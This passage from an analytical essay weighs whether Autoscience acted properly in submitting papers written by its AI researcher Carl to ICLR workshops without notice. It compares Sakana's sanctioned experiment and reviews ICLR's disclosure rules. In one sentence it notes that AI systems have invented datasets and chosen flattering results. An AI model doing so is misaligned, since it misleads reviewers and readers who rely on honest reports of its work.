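The second premise has a more serious difficulty. Reviewers who know they are testing a machine may judge its papers differently, so full notice could spoil the test. That is a reason not to tell reviewers which papers are AI-generated, but Autoscience could still have told the organisers, who could have decided on the reviewers' behalf how much to reveal.

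The harm to any one reviewer was small, perhaps the time it takes to read two pages and write a few comments. The strongest form of the objection is that Autoscience made a decision about reviewers' time that belonged to the workshop organisers, who recruit these volunteers and answer to them.

### Free evaluation and publicity

Alexander Doria, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, objected that companies were getting evaluation and publicity from academics for free. Expert assessment of a commercial product normally costs money, so on this view Autoscience should have paid for it.

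Human authors also benefit from peer review. Accepted papers help them get jobs and grants, and large technology companies regularly send their researchers' work to ICLR. If private gain made a submission improper, much of the conference would be improper. Carl's first papers were unusual because their review produced little beyond private gain. Researchers normally offer a result to their field and often review other people's papers in return. After Autoscience withdrew the papers, it still had the reviewers' verdict, but the workshops did not get the results.

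A year later, Autoscience still introduced itself with that verdict in its funding announcement, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated it in its coverage. The announcement does not mention the missing notice or the withdrawal.

This establishes the publicity, but it doesn't show that peer review brought in the $14 million. In the announcement, Yuri Sagalov of General Catalyst, the lead investor, talks about the pace and scale of experimentation and does not mention ICLR. The company's second credential is a silver medal in Kaggle Santa 2025, a machine learning competition with 3,300 teams. Kaggle ranks entries by score, so a result there can build credibility without using up reviewers' time. Doria's objection is therefore convincing about the benefit Autoscience received, but it goes too far if it condemns every company that gains from a review. There would be much less to complain about if the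 organisers had agreed to the test.

### The added load

Critics also worried about the extra work for reviewers. Autoscience is known to have submitted five papers, counting the later full-length one, while the workshops together expected about 3,685. At three reviewers per paper, the number Sakana's successful paper had, Autoscience's submissions would have required 15 of roughly 11,000 reviews, and Sakana's three would have required nine. The objection therefore applies almost as much to Sakana, which asked permission.

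The objection has more force if many companies do the same. Writing a paper takes a person weeks or months, which limits how many papers reviewers receive. A system like Carl removes that limit, and Cowan has spoken of running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. If 100,000 of them each submitted one paper a year, conferences would need 300,000 extra reviews a year, at three per paper. Yamada and colleagues list overwhelming the review process among the main risks of their own system.

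By November 2025, ICLR was dealing with a version of this problem and had announced that it was working out severe consequences for authors who spam it with many near-identical versions of a paper. Advance notice would not reduce the number of papers by itself, but it would let organisers set a cap, as ICBINB's organisers did with Sakana.

### Can a paper be disclosed and still be judged blind?

AI News quotes Autoscience as saying that research meeting scientific standards should not face "automatic disqualification" because of "who – or what – created it", and that work generated purely by AI "should be discernable from that produced by humans".

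The two statements are compatible with each other. They are also compatible with the company's conduct if "discernable" means discernible to the public after review, because Autoscience announced Carl's role almost as soon as the decisions were out. But the statement doesn't limit the word that way, and during review nobody at ICLR could discern Carl's role, even though the people deciding whether to accept the papers were among those with the most use for that information.

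The company could reply that disclosure would have led to the automatic disqualification it objects to. Panda's refusal shows this was a real possibility. But judging papers on their merits is a principle about how to review them, and it doesn't oblige a volunteer-run workshop to take part in a company's test. Sakana found another workshop after one turned it down.

Some evidence supports the fear that disclosure biases reviewers. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions from 0 to 10. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points, when the section said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments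 and drafted the text, with the authors checking each step. All six gave lower ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when it said that AI had done everything.

According to Autoscience, Carl's later papers fall somewhere between those last two statements. A penalty of 0.48 points can decide a borderline case. The AI Scientist-v2's successful paper averaged 6.33, so the penalty would have put it below the threshold of 6.

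These reviewers were AIs, however, and Carl's were presumably human. Leysen and colleagues know of no study testing whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating. The research they cite on human readers is mixed. People tend to trust those who disclose AI use less, and an "AI-generated" label hurts mainly when readers take it to mean full automation. But machine learning experts who knew which abstracts a language model had written or edited gave every version, including the human one, higher ratings than experts who had to guess.

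A reviewer may also have good reason to want to know that a paper was AI-generated. AI systems have invented datasets and picked flattering results, and a reviewer who knows a paper's origin can ask to see the code. Leysen and colleagues accept that doubt can be justified, but they argue that it should lead reviewers to examine the evidence more closely, not to give a lower rating by default. They suggest that venues using AI reviewers could collect the disclosure statement without passing it to those reviewers. The same arrangement would work with human reviewers, and it would have met Autoscience's concern about bias while still informing the organisers.

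Sakana's method goes further by warning reviewers about the whole pool. If a reviewer had received three of ICBINB's 43 papers at random, the chance that at least one was Sakana's would have been about 20%. That is high enough to give reviewers a meaningful choice about taking part, but too low to identify any particular paper as a machine's. So review can stay blind after disclosure, though reviewers will be somewhat suspicious of the papers in general.

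### Which papers Autoscience withdrew

The withdrawal AI News reported in March 2025 most likely covered the three accepted tiny papers, since the article is about those. The full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, remained on ICLR's website.

Autoscience withdrew the papers after acceptance because it wanted to avoid unnecessary controversy while conference organisers wrote guidelines for such papers. But those guidelines didn't exist when the company submitted the papers either. If their absence was a good reason to withdraw, it was also a good reason to ask before submitting.

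Sakana also withdrew its paper, for a similar reason. Yamada and colleagues did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards. But Sakana had committed to withdrawing before it knew the result, and the organisers knew what would happen to the papers. Autoscience's withdrawal kept the first papers out of the workshops' programmes but came too late to give anyone a choice about reviewing them.

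The full-length paper makes the company's reasoning harder to follow. Autoscience announced the paper's acceptance in April, before ICLR issued its policy for 2026 in August. Leaving the paper in place would make sense if the workshop's organisers had known its origin and agreed to keep it. Neither Buntz's article nor ICLR's listing indicates whether they did.

The timing only partly answers the question. If Autoscience submitted the paper in February with the others, reviewers probably assessed it before Carl became public, and ICLR's statement of 19 March should apply to it too. If the workshop received it later, the organisers may have known about Carl from the news, but that would not count as notice from the company.

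The abstract on ICLR's website uses the usual "we" and does not mention Carl or AI authorship, so anyone who finds the paper there would take it for human work unless they learned otherwise from the full text or the author list. *The AI Scientist-v2*, Sakana's report on its own experiment, is listed under the ICBINB workshop, and its abstract openly discusses the AI-generated papers, so Sakana's listing better meets Autoscience's standard that AI work should be discernible.

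### What the rules required then and now

Autoscience does not appear to have broken an explicit rule. ICLR's author guide for the 2025 main conference does not require authors to disclose the use of language models. But the unnamed workshops that accepted Carl's first papers could have added their own rules.

The guide did require all ICLR participants to follow the conference's Code of Ethics. According to ICLR's policy for 2026, that code requires that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged", and the 2026 programme chairs based their new disclosure rule on it. The code supports a duty to credit Carl eventually better than it supports a duty to warn organisers, because an acknowledgement can wait for the final version of a paper. The chairs also conceded that the implications of the policy for language models might not be immediately clear, which weakens the case that Autoscience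 already had a duty to disclose Carl's role in 2025.

The 2025 guide also encouraged authors to discuss possible ethical problems in their submissions and let them post comments that only the organisers could see. Those provisions were for the main conference, but they show that raising such questions was ordinary. A company unsure about the rules could have written to the workshop's organisers.

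ICLR's 2026 policy removed most of the doubt. Authors must disclose any use of a language model in both the paper and the submission form, and a human author is responsible for the work even if a model produced all of the research. Violations can lead to rejection without review. Under these rules, Autoscience could not have submitted Carl's papers to the main conference without notice. Reviewers would also have seen the disclosure, although the policy does not give them the option Sakana offered of declining to review AI-generated papers.

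ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 requires a disclosure section in every paper. Authors must report whether AI proposed hypotheses, helped design experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. Disclosure is only recommended for using AI to draft parts of the paper, find relevant literature or format references. Most of what Autoscience credits to Carl would fall under mandatory disclosure.

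Such rules depend on honest authors. Scientific American reported that journals and conferences usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI-generated work. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Aaron Schein, one of the ICBINB organisers who agreed to Sakana's experiment, told Scientific American that nobody will be able to take away the power to generate such papers.

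Another approach is to give AI-generated papers their own venue. Autoscience planned a workshop for NeurIPS 2025, but it is unclear whether the company ever proposed it. Its 2026 funding announcement, which lists its achievements, does not mention a workshop.

Other researchers held a conference of this kind online on 22 October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that every paper had to list an AI system as first author, though people could be co-authors. Each submission had to include a checklist stating how much AI had contributed at each stage. Three language models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions, a human expert also read the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the programme committee accepted 48. This arrangement meets all the main objections to Autoscience's conduct, because everyone involved knew what they were reviewing and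 people had to read fewer than a third of the papers. However, acceptance there is weaker evidence of how Carl would fare against human authors, which is what Autoscience wanted to demonstrate.

The audits of code and logs that Shah proposes would provide a check that disclosure alone can't. But an audit takes longer than reading a two-page paper, and organisers can only ask for the logs if they know an AI system did the work.
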